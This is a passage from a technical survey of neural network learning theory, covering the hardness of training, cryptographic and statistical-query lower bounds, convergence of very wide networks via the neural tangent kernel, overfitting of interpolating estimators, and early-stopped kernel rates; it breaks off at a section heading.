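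Grohs and Voigtlaender took the phrase "theory-to-practice gap" from numerical tests by Adcock and Dexter (2020, *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*), who trained fully connected ReLU networks on exact function values at up to about a thousand random points. They compared the networks with compressed sensing, which solves a convex problem to look for a few large coefficients among about 3,000 polynomials. On a very smooth function of eight variables, compressed sensing reached nearly eight correct digits and the networks no more than three. On a less smooth function of eight variables, compressed sensing stopped at an error of about 0.02, and the best networks reached about a fifth of that. On a function that jumps from 0 to 1 across a plane, compressed sensing did not converge in two or more dimensions, and the networks reached at most two correct digits.

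Compressed sensing reached eight digits of accuracy with the same number of samples, so the samples contained enough information and training failed to extract it. These tests therefore do not demonstrate the sampling barrier. Part of the shortfall may come from the stopping rule. The single-precision runs ended once the mean squared training error fell below 5 × 10^(−7), which corresponds to a typical error of 0.0007. But in double precision, with a far stricter rule, the networks still rarely passed four digits. For the jump, a network with five nonzero weights can come within √ε of the target in root mean square if it uses a weight of size 1/ε. Three digits would require a weight of a million, and the trained weights never grew large enough.

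Adcock and Dexter also proved that a network designed to emulate polynomials, with a suitable cost function, matches the guarantee of compressed sensing from the same number of samples. Like compressed sensing, such a network therefore performs poorly on functions with jumps.

### The hardness of exact training

The empirical risk minimiser raises a different difficulty, which is purely one of computing time. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three neurons has weights that correctly classify a given list of labelled points. In their network, two hidden neurons each test which side of a hyperplane the input lies on, and the output neuron outputs 1 only if both tests succeed. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists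 believe that no such algorithm exists.

In that proof the number of inputs d grows. If d and the number k of hidden neurons are both fixed, exact training of a network with one hidden layer takes polynomial time. Raman Arora and colleagues showed this in 2018 for ReLU networks, with an algorithm that tries every way k hyperplanes can divide the n training points. The number of ways is of order n^(dk), so the running time is no longer polynomial when k grows with n, which it must to reach an optimal rate. Vincent Froese and Christoph Hertrich proved in 2023 that exact training is NP-hard when k is not fixed, even if d = 2.

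Efficient learning may still be possible. The hardness proofs construct special data sets, and a random sample from a smooth function may be easier to fit. The optimal rate also tolerates a small optimisation error, and a learner need not return a network from the prescribed class. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, recall an example of this last point by Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant. It concerns rules that add up some of the inputs and compare the sum with a threshold, so that every weight is 0 or 1. Unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can learn these rules if it must return a rule of the same kind. (RP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve quickly with one-sided error.) The problem becomes easy if the learner may use arbitrary weights.

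Any proof that efficient learning is impossible must rest on an unproved assumption. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly also has a fast algorithm. One such problem is to decide whether any sparse network with weights rounded to a fine grid, as in the proof of the oracle inequality, has a training error below a given level. Solving it repeatedly would give a near-minimiser of the training error in polynomial time, and this near-minimiser would reach the compositional rate. An unconditional proof that no efficient algorithm reaches that rate would therefore also prove P ≠ NP.

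Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed in 2008 that the standard types of reduction cannot prove the reverse direction, from P ≠ NP to the hardness of learning by any means, unless a large part of complexity theory collapses. Blanc and colleagues avoided this obstacle by limiting the number of examples. Their target function is defined by a logical formula with d variables, and its input consists of a formula and a position i. If the input formula is the one that defines the target, the output is the i-th bit of the formula's first satisfying assignment, written in an error-correcting code. Otherwise, the output is zero.

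One informative example reveals the formula. A learner with unlimited time can then search for the assignment, so a constant number of examples suffices. With a number of examples proportional to d, a learner sees most of the code word and needs no search. Suppose a fast learner needed only s examples, where s is much smaller than d. One could then solve the formula by running this learner with each of the 2^s possible lists of labels, decoding every result, and checking whether it satisfies the formula. The randomised exponential time hypothesis states that satisfiability takes time exponential in d even with random choices, which rules out this procedure when s is below some fixed fraction of d. Under this hypothesis, efficient learning therefore needs on the order of d examples, even though a constant number contains enough information.

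This is the first lower bound from NP-hardness that also covers learners free to return any predictor. Such a gap would make an optimal statistical rate unreachable in practice. However, the result applies to a target that looks up an encoded answer, unlike a smooth regression function, and the gap closes once the learner has enough examples.

### From secret codes to hard targets

Cryptography gives stronger conclusions, which hold no matter how many examples a polynomial-time learner uses. A halfspace is the set of inputs that satisfy one linear inequality, and an intersection of halfspaces is the set of inputs that satisfy several at once. A threshold neuron can test each inequality, and an output neuron can check that they all hold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats intersections of halfspaces as a special class of two-layer threshold networks.

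Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov used a public-key cryptosystem by Oded Regev to prove that such networks are hard to learn. Anyone can encrypt a bit with the public key, but only the owner of a secret number h can decrypt it. The ciphertext is a whole number w, less than some M, and w has B binary digits w₀, w₁, and so on. To decrypt it, the owner computes wh/M. The bit was 0 if the result is within 1/4 of a whole number, and 1 otherwise.

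The reduction first turns decryption into an intersection of halfspaces. Since w is the sum of the terms 2^j·wⱼ, the owner's result is the sum of wⱼ·(2^j·h/M). Whole numbers do not affect the decision, so one can replace each factor 2^j·h/M by its fractional part cⱼ. The new sum S = Σ cⱼwⱼ lies between 0 and B. The bit is 0 exactly when S avoids the B intervals from k + 1/4 to k + 3/4, for k = 0, …, B − 1. Avoiding one of them means that

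(S − k − 1/4)(S − k − 3/4) > 0.

This inequality is quadratic in the digits, but treating each product of two digits as a separate input makes it linear. Decryption is therefore an intersection of B halfspaces in about B²/2 inputs. Adding unused inputs can make the number of halfspaces an arbitrarily small positive power of the number of inputs.

Now suppose there is an efficient learner for these intersections. An eavesdropper who has only the public key can generate as many labelled examples as the learner needs by encrypting random bits. The learner returns a predictor, of any form, that is right on, say, 90% of fresh ciphertexts, and the eavesdropper uses it to decrypt other people's messages. Regev had proved that breaking the system would give an efficient approximate solution to the unique shortest vector problem, which asks for the shortest nonzero vector in a high-dimensional lattice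 when all others not parallel to it are much longer. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) states the resulting theorem that, if this problem is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm learns intersections of d^c halfspaces on d binary inputs, for any constant c > 0.

Later work reduced the number of halfspaces but needed stronger assumptions. Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi assumed that local pseudorandom generators exist, which stretch a short random string into a polynomially longer one that looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits. Stefan Tiegel assumed that even quantum computers need nearly exponential time to solve certain lattice problems. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) is the newest result and concerns juntas, functions of d binary inputs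 that depend on only κ of them. LWE stands for learning with errors, the problem of distinguishing linear equations with small random errors from completely random ones.

| Target with d inputs | Assumption | Source |
|---|---|---|
| d^c halfspaces, any c > 0 | The unique shortest vector problem has no polynomial-time approximation | Klivans and Sherstov |
| Slightly more than log log d halfspaces | Lattice problems take subexponential time even on quantum computers | Tiegel |
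| Any growing number of halfspaces | Local pseudorandom generators exist | Daniely and Vardi |
| Juntas with κ slightly above log log d · log log log d | LWE in dimension m has no algorithm with running time 2^o(m) | Vardi |

Juntas matter here because compositional theory also relies on functions of few variables. A learner can try every set of κ inputs in time d^O(κ), which is polynomial for fixed κ. For κ = log d, Vardi showed that, under the assumption in the table, no learner can reduce the exponent log d by more than a factor of about (log log d)². That assumption is the hardness of LWE, which is central to modern cryptography, while earlier hardness results for juntas rested on two less familiar assumptions. However, Vardi's result requires LWE to resist much longer attacks than Klivans and Sherstov's theorem does.

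For general circuits, a weaker assumption is enough. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. If one exists, then so do pseudorandom functions, which a small circuit can compute from a secret key but which no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from a random function. An efficient learner that predicted the labels better than chance could distinguish them, so hardness of learning follows from the definition, as Blanc and colleagues point out. A ReLU network of polynomial size can simulate the circuit, so general networks are hard to learn even when the inputs are uniformly random bits. An exact minimiser would need only on the order of d examples to find a good candidate, because a key of d bits leaves only 2^d candidates.

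### Statistical queries

The cryptographic proofs use binary inputs, or inputs with a special distribution. For real-valued inputs and a single hidden layer, *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Song, Vempala and colleagues, 2017) proves a bound that needs no unproved assumption but covers only statistical-query algorithms. Instead of individual examples, such an algorithm receives averages of functions it chooses over the data distribution, and each average may be off by about the sampling error of t examples. A gradient is an average of this kind, so the bound applies to training with batches of about t examples, provided that the training would still work with the worst errors allowed.

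The hard targets are waves. For a set S of input coordinates, the target is

f_S(x) = wave(sum of xᵢ over i in S),

where sigmoid neurons of steepness s form a wave with a period of order 1/s. The network needs about s√d neurons, apart from logarithms. The inputs are independent, with a log-concave distribution such as the normal. For t of order s²d, any statistical-query algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in d to do even slightly better than a constant prediction. The theorem also requires the queries to change smoothly with the response, as the gradients of common loss functions do.

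There are 2^d sets S, and two typical ones differ in many coordinates. The sum over those coordinates varies by about √d, which is many periods of the wave. Knowing one target therefore gives almost no information about the other, and each query can rule out only a small fraction of the candidates. Song and colleagues trained networks on such waves and saw a threshold in s√d, above which stochastic gradient descent predicted no better than a constant function.

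Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for normally distributed inputs, algorithms limited to correlations between the response and functions of the input need d^Ω(k) queries to learn a hidden layer of k neurons. For targets with one hidden direction, the information exponent and the generative exponent measure similar computational requirements.

Sitan Chen and colleagues extended the hardness result to networks with two hidden layers in 2022. Their bound covers all statistical queries, with normal inputs and noiseless responses. They also proved hardness for every polynomial-time learner, assuming that learning with rounding, a relative of LWE, is hard. Their construction feeds the signs of the normal inputs to a hard binary function. A continuous network cannot compute a sign exactly near zero, so the construction makes the output zero whenever some input is too close to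 zero.

Statistical-query bounds don't apply to methods that use examples individually. For example, a parity function computes whether the number of ones among certain unknown input bits is odd. Learning it takes exponentially many statistical queries, but an algorithm with access to noise-free examples can find the bits quickly by solving linear equations.

### What remains open at fixed dimension

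All the lower bounds on running time or queries for learning by any method assume that the number of inputs, d, grows. At fixed d, a factor of 2^d is a constant, and standard nonparametric methods recover a wave of fixed steepness given enough data. The theorems therefore limit how good the constants C(d) and n₀(d) of an efficient method can be, but do not determine the exponent of n.

The compositional class shows what is left. If a chain has a fixed number of layers and each piece depends on a fixed number of variables, the whole function depends on at most T inputs, where T is the product of these numbers. An efficient method can try every set of T inputs, fit local polynomials to each, and keep the fit with the smallest error on held-out data. Consider

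f₀(x) = g(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)),

where all the pieces have smoothness 2. With 100 inputs there are about 3.9 million sets of four, and this search reaches Stone's rate for four variables, n^(−1/2), in polynomial time. The minimax rate for the composition is n^(−2/3). None of the barriers above decides whether an efficient method can get from one to the other.

The hard targets are also unusual, but this argument has limits. Daniely, Nathan Srebro and Vardi showed in 2023 that, if local pseudorandom generators exist, learning one-hidden-layer networks stays hard after small random changes to the weights and the input distribution. Yifan Zhu, Hong Jun Jeon and Benjamin Van Roy (2022) found that learning can be efficient when the weights are fully random. They drew the weights of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, the teacher, from a natural distribution and trained other networks on its outputs.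 Stochastic gradient descent with automatic width selection reached a small error, and the numbers of examples and gradient computations it needed were nearly linear in the input dimension and the teacher's width. Jeon and Van Roy had shown that the number of examples an optimal learner needs is about the number of weights in the teacher divided by the target error.

In 2024, Antoine Maillard and colleagues made the comparison exact for a teacher whose neurons square their input. They derived the smallest error any method can achieve when the number of examples grows like d². In their experiments without noise, gradient descent averaged over many random starts appeared to match this error. Both experiments average over teachers, so they do not contradict lower bounds for the worst teacher. They also let d grow, so they give no rate in n for smooth functions at fixed d.

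Gradient training adds no further barrier if one can design the network freely. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a family of binary functions from examples, stochastic gradient descent on a suitable network of polynomial size can also learn it. The starting weights encode the algorithm, and the updates store each example in the weights. If the construction carries over to rounded real numbers, gradient descent could imitate local polynomial fitting and reach Stone's rate. A proof that gradient descent fails must therefore restrict the network or its starting weights, or show that every efficient algorithm fails.

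Abbe and Sandon's simulation uses one example per step. They also proved that gradient descent with large batches and enough noise in the gradients cannot learn parities in polynomially many steps, whatever the starting weights. With Pritish Kamath, Eran Malach and Srebro, they later traced the difference to numerical precision. Gradient training can imitate any method that learns from examples if the rounding error is small enough relative to the batch size, but if the error is too large, gradient training can do only what statistical-query methods can.

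## Very wide networks trained to zero error

Exact training is NP-hard when the size of the network is fixed in advance, but gradient descent can do it if the network is wide enough. Several groups proved this in late 2018. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) covers deep ones. In both cases, gradient descent from random weights drives the training error to zero in polynomial time, whatever the responses are. Most later theory of wide networks builds on the mechanism behind these proofs.

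### A linear equation for the residual

With one hidden layer of m neurons, the network is

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ aᵣ · max(wᵣ·x, 0).

Each output weight aᵣ is +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. Training changes only the weight vectors wᵣ, which start from a standard normal distribution. The inputs have length one, and no two are parallel. Write uᵢ for the network's current output at the training input Xᵢ. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps on ½ Σ (uᵢ − Yᵢ)² moves the weights with velocity

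Σⱼ (Yⱼ − uⱼ) · (gradient of uⱼ).

By the chain rule, the outputs then change at the rate

duᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ · (Yⱼ − uⱼ),

where Hᵢⱼ is the inner product of the gradients of uᵢ and uⱼ. A neuron is active at x if wᵣ·x ≥ 0, and for this network

Hᵢⱼ = (Xᵢ·Xⱼ) · (share of neurons active at both Xᵢ and Xⱼ).

The residual r = Y − u, a list of n numbers, therefore satisfies

dr/dt = −H(t) r.

This equation is exact at every width, but H(t) changes whenever a neuron switches on or off at one of the inputs. If H were constant, the part of the residual along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ would shrink like e^(−λt), so the part with the smallest eigenvalue would shrink slowest.

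As the width grows, the starting matrix H(0) approaches a fixed matrix H^∞. For two inputs at an angle θ, the share of neurons active at both tends to (π − θ)/(2π). Du and colleagues proved that the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of H^∞ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

For example, if two training inputs are 60 degrees apart, the average of their residuals shrinks at a rate set by the eigenvalue 2/3, and the difference at a rate set by the eigenvalue 1/3. If the inputs are one degree apart, the eigenvalues are 0.997 and 0.003, so the network fits the average of the two responses about 350 times as fast as their difference. A smooth regression function hardly changes over one degree, so the difference between the responses is mostly noise.

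### The width condition

Large width keeps H(t) nearly constant because each neuron contributes only a term of order 1/√m to the output. The outputs can move all the way to the responses while every weight vector stays close to its start. Du and colleagues combined two bounds, where δ is the permitted probability of failure:

- A neuron can switch at an input only if its weight vector moves past the switching point. If no weight vector has moved farther than R, this requires a start within R of that point, which has probability at most about R. For R of order δλ₀/n², the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) stays above λ₀/2.
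- While the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2, the residual shrinks exponentially, and no weight vector travels farther than order n/(λ₀√(δm)).

Each bound assumes what the other one delivers. To break the circle, consider the first moment at which some weight vector has moved by R. The second bound holds up to that moment, so if n/(λ₀√(δm)) is smaller than R, the vector cannot have moved that far and the moment never comes. Solving for m gives the condition

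m ≥ constant · n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³),

under which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖r(t)‖² ≤ e^(−λ₀t) · ‖r(0)‖² at all times t.

The same width is enough for ordinary gradient descent with a step size η of order λ₀/n². Each step then multiplies the squared residual by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2.

For 1,000 examples, n⁶ is 10^18. Every diagonal entry of H^∞ is 1/2, so λ₀ is at most 1/2. With δ = 0.1 and the constant set to one, the condition therefore requires at least 1.6 × 10^22 neurons. The required width is much larger for inputs in few dimensions, because some of them lie very close together. Among 1,000 random points on an ordinary sphere, the closest two are typically about 0.003 radians apart, which alone pushes λ₀ below 0.0005 and the required width above 10^34.

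Du and colleagues also trained networks on 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions, using far fewer neurons than their theorem requires. As expected from the proof, wider networks reduced the training error faster, a smaller fraction of their neurons switched between active and inactive, and their weight vectors stayed closer to their starting values. The mechanism in the proof therefore seems to operate at these smaller widths too.

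### The neural tangent kernel and the kernel regime

The neural tangent kernel of a network f maps two inputs x and x′ to the inner product of the gradients of f(x) and f(x′) with respect to the weights. H is the matrix of its values on pairs of training inputs. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the kernel in 2018 and showed that, in the limit of infinite width, it does not depend on the random starting weights and stays constant during training.

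Training is in the kernel regime, also called lazy training, when the kernel stays nearly constant. The network then behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights w₀:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + (gradient at w₀) · (w − w₀).

The approximation is linear in the weights but not in x. The gradient at w₀ gives a fixed list of features of x, and training only chooses how to weight them. Each hidden neuron responds to almost the same direction after training as it did before. Networks with an output factor of 1/m instead of 1/√m can leave this regime.

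If the network starts from the zero function, the linear equation has an explicit solution at every input x:

f_t(x) = k(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ (I − e^(−tH)) Y,

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs. This is kernel gradient flow with the tangent kernel. As t grows, the exponential disappears and k(x)ᵀH⁻¹Y remains. This limit passes through every response, and among all functions that do so it has the smallest norm in the function space belonging to the kernel. For common kernels in fixed dimension, the norm measures the size of the function's derivatives. Whether a very wide network predicts well after complete training therefore depends on how well this minimum-norm interpolant predicts.

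### Deeper and narrower networks

Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that both gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent converge for deep ReLU networks, including convolutional and residual ones. They showed that the training error is almost convex in a large neighbourhood of the random start. The required width and number of steps are polynomial in n, the depth, and the inverse of the smallest distance between two inputs. They acknowledged that the polynomials are large.

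*Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2018) puts the width required by Allen-Zhu, Li and Song's theorem at n^30·H^30, for n training examples and H hidden layers. Its own theorem for residual networks, in which each layer adds a small correction to its input, requires a width of only n⁴·H² but needs a smooth activation function. Allen-Zhu and colleagues objected that this width also depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix, which could be tiny and could depend on n and the depth.

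Later proofs needed much smaller networks. Samet Oymak and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi reduced the requirement for one hidden layer to about n² weights. Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky showed that for classification with the logistic loss, a width that grows only like a power of log n can suffice, according to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025). *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (Kawaguchi and Huang, 2019) needed only about n weights, and no network with fewer than n weights can fit every data set of size n.

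However, the proof of this last result sets the step size to zero for all weights except those of the output layer, as Kohler and Krzyżak (2019) pointed out in *Over-parametrized deep neural networks do not generalize well*. Training therefore reduces to linear least squares on random features, which is a convex problem.

| Theorem | Network | Size required, leading power of n | For n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
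| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep, ReLU | n^30 neurons per layer | 10^90 |
| Du and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU | n⁶ neurons | 10^18 |
| Du and colleagues | Deep residual, smooth activation | n⁴ neurons per layer | 10^12 |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | One hidden layer | n² weights | 10^6 |
| Kawaguchi and Huang | Deep, only the output layer moves | n weights | 10^3 |

In practice, moderately large networks can fit their training data perfectly. Kawaguchi and Huang trained an 18-layer residual network with 11 million weights to 100% training accuracy on several image data sets, and on 50,000 random images with random labels. Several earlier theorems require at least n⁸ weights for n training examples, which is about 4 × 10^37 weights for 50,000 images.

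Recent work has improved the estimate of training speed and extended the results to more networks. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) assumes a width of order one over the square of the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. It also tightens the speed estimate by using the alignment between the responses and the kernel's eigenvectors, since gradient descent quickly fits responses that lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, goes beyond the kernel regime and covers transformers, among other architectures. From almost every start, gradient descent ends near a stationary point, where the gradient vanishes, and outside an exceptional set of weights every stationary point is a global minimum. One block of the network still has to be wide, and the result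 again concerns only the training error.

### What zero training error leaves open

The convergence theorems hold for arbitrary responses and involve no regression function. In their experiments, Du and colleagues used normal random numbers unrelated to the inputs as responses, so the regression function was zero and a network that fitted the responses was fitting only noise.

Under the model Y = f₀(X) + noise, zero training error means that f̂(Xᵢ) − f₀(Xᵢ) equals the noise in the i-th response. The mean squared distance between f̂ and f₀ at the training inputs is therefore the noise variance, no matter how large n is. The risk is measured at new inputs, so it can still be small if f̂ is close to f₀ at most points between the training inputs. Zero training error does not guarantee this. The nearest-neighbor rule, which predicts the response of the nearest training input, also has zero training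 error, but in fixed dimension its risk tends to the noise variance as n grows.

This seems to conflict with the good predictions of image classifiers that reach zero training error. Schmidt-Hieber's explanation was that nearly all labels in common image collections are correct, so the task is closer to interpolating a noiseless function than to removing noise. Fitting noisy responses exactly makes predictions worse, an effect that is hard to see when the labels are clean.

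### The spline argument

Schmidt-Hieber supported the conjecture that interpolating networks are inconsistent under noise, meaning that their risk does not tend to zero, with an argument about a single input variable and a shallow ReLU network with a fixed first layer. Apart from a slight smoothing of the ReLU, the network is

f(x) = Σ aⱼ · max(x − tⱼ, 0),

with fixed kinks tⱼ, at least one between any two neighbouring training inputs. Only the coefficients aⱼ change, so this is linear regression.

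Stochastic gradient descent, started from zero with a suitable step size, converges to the interpolating coefficients with the smallest sum of squares. Each coefficient determines the second derivative of f on one small interval. With the right scaling, the sum of squares equals the integral of f″(x)², so training finds the interpolant with the least total curvature among those the network can represent. Among all twice differentiable interpolants, the natural cubic spline, a chain of smoothly joined cubic polynomials, has the least total curvature. The trained network should therefore lie close to the spline through the noisy points.

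That spline does not approach f₀. With symmetric noise, four neighbouring responses all lie above f₀ with probability 1/16, and near such a group the spline tends to stay above f₀ by an amount comparable to the noise. More data bring these groups closer together, but the groups still cover a fixed fraction of the line. The average squared error therefore does not vanish.

Known theorems establish the convergence to minimum-norm coefficients for linear systems and the minimum-curvature property of the spline. Schmidt-Hieber only sketched the step from the spline to the trained network. He believed the claim extends to deep networks, where he expected a different spline.

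Later work proved much of this in the kernel regime. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) considers the tangent kernel of fully connected ReLU networks of any fixed depth, with inputs spread over part of a sphere of fixed dimension d ≥ 2. It proves that kernel gradient flow is inconsistent if it runs until the training error falls below the noise variance by a fixed fraction, such as 10%. Adding a small ridge penalty does not restore consistency if the training error still falls below the noise variance by a fixed fraction.

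The proof makes the spline picture quantitative by adding up the volumes of the regions where the fitted function is wrong. In d dimensions, neighbouring training inputs are about n^(−1/d) apart. A function with moderate derivatives that reproduces the noise at one input stays wrong over a region of about that width, whose volume is of order 1/n. There are on the order of n such regions, so the total error does not shrink as n grows.

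*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to interpolants that only approximately minimise a norm. The norm measures roughness by the p-th power of derivatives up to order k, for k between d/p and 1.5·d/p. If an interpolant's norm is at most γ times the smallest possible, its risk stays above a constant times γ^(−pd/(kp−d)). For ten inputs (d = 10), p = 2 and k = 6, the exponent is −10, so doubling the permitted norm divides this lower bound by about a thousand. The bound is therefore weak for very rough interpolants.

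### A worst case for near-minimisers

Kohler and Krzyżak proved that there is a gap between training error and risk for a specific network trained by gradient descent on all its weights. The network is a weighted sum of many small logistic networks. The output weights start at zero, and the other weights start at random values between −n⁴ and n⁴. There are so many small networks that, for each training input, at least one of them is almost 1 at that input and almost 0 at all the other inputs. Gradient descent can then fit each response separately. With high probability, the final training error is within 1/(n log n) of the smallest that any function could achieve.

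The computation is polynomial in n for fixed d, but the exponents are very large. With one input variable and the smallest permitted design, the theorem uses n^37 small networks and 2·n^97 gradient steps.

To bound the risk from below, Kohler and Krzyżak chose inputs drawn uniformly from n grid points and responses set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss. The regression function is then zero, which is as smooth as a function can be. A network with nearly minimal training error must be close to the average response at every grid point in the sample. About 37% of the grid points appear exactly once, and there the average is +1 or −1. Reproducing the averages exactly gives a risk of at least about 0.48. The theorem, which allows for an inexact fit, guarantees a risk of at least 1/6 for large n.

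Stone's rate for smooth functions still holds when the inputs may have such discrete distributions, and other estimators reach it, but the worst-case risk of this network does not tend to zero. The lower bound applies to any estimator that nearly minimises the training error over all functions, whether or not it is a network.

The grid becomes finer as n grows, so this result concerns the worst case at each sample size. On a fixed finite grid, every point would eventually receive many responses and their averages would converge. Mikhail Belkin, Alexander Rakhlin and Alexandre Tsybakov had constructed interpolating estimators that attain optimal rates. Their theorem assumes that the density of the inputs lies between two positive constants, which excludes the grid. An estimator with zero training error can therefore attain an optimal rate under their assumption, but zero training error does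 not guarantee it.

### When fitting the noise does little harm

Theorists call overfitting benign when the risk still tends to its optimum, tempered when it levels off at a positive value, and catastrophic when it grows without bound. The best understood benign case is linear regression with the minimum-norm interpolant. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) restates the typical condition that a few directions of the input carry most of the signal, while the remaining directions are numerous and have similar variance.

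The many weak directions absorb the noise. If their number N is much larger than n, the weak parts of any two examples are almost orthogonal, so the interpolant can fit each noise value along its own direction. A fresh input barely overlaps with any of these directions, so the fitted noise adds only about n/N times the noise variance to the risk. With 1,000 examples and a million weak directions, that is 0.1% of the variance. The 2026 paper also proves benign overfitting for several other norms and shows that, for the sum of absolute values, the outcome can differ sharply between normal and other input distributions.

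Standard kernels in fixed dimension also have infinitely many directions, but the variances fall off too quickly for enough of them to be of similar size. This is why most positive results for networks, several of which Karhadkar and colleagues review, require very high-dimensional inputs. Guy Kornowski and colleagues studied two-layer networks on data where every example had the same true label but some labels were flipped. Overfitting was benign when the input dimension d was at least of order n² log n, or about seven million for n = 1,000 examples, but only tempered when d = 1. For minimum-norm two-layer networks with one input variable, Nirmit Joshi and colleagues found that overfitting was tempered in absolute error but catastrophic in squared error, which defines the risk here.

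Classification is more forgiving than regression, because a fitted error matters only where it changes the predicted class.

Haas and colleagues showed that interpolation can reach optimal rates even in fixed dimension if the interpolant has large enough derivatives. They took a smooth kernel and added a second one of small height ρ that is almost zero except at very short distances. The second kernel adds approximately ρ times the identity to the kernel matrix on the training inputs, so the coefficients are those of ridge regression with penalty ρ. At a typical new input the second kernel vanishes, so the prediction is the ridge prediction. The interpolant stays close to f₀ except in a very thin spike at each training input, where it reaches the noisy response.

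For wide networks, the corresponding change is to add a small, rapidly oscillating sine wave to the ReLU. Haas and colleagues trained finite two-layer networks with this activation on small, low-dimensional data sets, and the networks predicted well at zero training error. Removing the sine wave after training left the smooth part of the fit.

A network can also have far more weights than examples without fitting the noise. In *Nonasymptotic Theory for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Wang and Lin (2024) added a penalty on the size of the weights to the training error. Once the width exceeds about √(n/(d log n)), the estimation error stops growing and remains of order √(d log n / n). The resulting rate is minimax optimal for very wide networks over a suitable class. But the theorem concerns the global minimiser of the penalised training error, and Wang and Lin did not prove that gradient descent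 finds it. Zhou and colleagues proved optimal rates for early stopping, which avoids this difficulty.

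## Early-stopped gradient descent at the optimal kernel rate

In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues proved that deep ReLU networks trained by early-stopped gradient descent reach the minimax-optimal rate over a class of functions defined by the networks' tangent kernel. Compositional functions form a different class, for which the kernel rate can be far from optimal.

### The kernel's function space

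Besides comparing pairs of inputs, a kernel K turns any function f into a smoother one, by averaging over a random input X:

(Af)(x) = E[K(x, X) · f(X)].

The kernel's eigenfunctions φ₁, φ₂, … keep their shape under this averaging and only shrink, by factors λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … called eigenvalues. If the inputs are uniformly distributed on a circle, the eigenfunctions of the tangent kernel are sine and cosine waves, and waves of higher frequency have smaller eigenvalues.

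Write the regression function as f₀ = Σ cᵢφᵢ. It belongs to the kernel's function space (the reproducing kernel Hilbert space) if Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ is finite, so its coefficients must become small wherever the eigenvalues do. The source condition generalises this requirement:

Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ^(2b) ≤ B².

With b = 1/2, it describes the function space itself. A smaller b allows rougher functions from outside the space, and a larger b requires smoother ones. Here b measures smoothness relative to the kernel, while a denotes smoothness in the ordinary sense, meaning the number of derivatives.

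The second quantity is the capacity g, a number between 0 and 1 for which

Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ) ≤ constant · λ^(−g) for every λ > 0.

Each term of this sum is close to 1 if λᵢ is much larger than λ and close to 0 if λᵢ is much smaller, so the sum roughly counts the eigenvalues above λ. Eigenvalues that decay like i^(−1/g) satisfy the condition. The condition always holds with g = 1, because the eigenvalues of this tangent kernel add up to at most one. The case g = 0 corresponds to a kernel with finitely many nonzero eigenvalues.

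For a two-layer ReLU network with inputs uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, λᵢ decays like i^(−d/(d−1)), which gives g = (d − 1)/d. The eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, whose degree k acts as a frequency. About k^(d−1) of them have degree at most k, so the eigenvalue at degree k is of order k^(−d). The source condition therefore multiplies a squared coefficient at frequency k by k^(2bd), just as a bound on derivatives of order bd would, so a = bd. Membership in the function space (b = 1/2) requires about five derivatives when d = 10 and fifty when d = 100.

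### The stopping time

When gradient descent in the kernel's function space starts from zero, the error along φᵢ at time t is about e^(−λᵢt) times its initial value, where t is the step size times the number of steps. By time t, training has fitted the directions with λᵢ above 1/t and barely changed the fit along the others.

There are about t^g fitted directions, and fitting each one adds noise of order 1/n to the risk. The squared coefficients along the remaining directions add up to at most B²·t^(−2b), by the source condition. The risk is therefore of order

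t^g/n + t^(−2b).

The two terms balance at t = n^(1/(2b+g)), where both equal n^(−2b/(2b+g)).

No method can do better in the worst case if the eigenvalues really decay like i^(−1/g). The lower bound uses targets with a coefficient of +1/√n or −1/√n in each of the first N directions. As with the bumps in the lower bound for compositional functions, the noise hides the signs, so any method has a worst-case risk of at least order N/n. These targets satisfy the source condition as long as N/n is at most of order N^(−2b/g). We can therefore choose N = n^(g/(2b+g)), which again gives the rate n^(−2b/(2b+g)).

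### The theorem for deep networks

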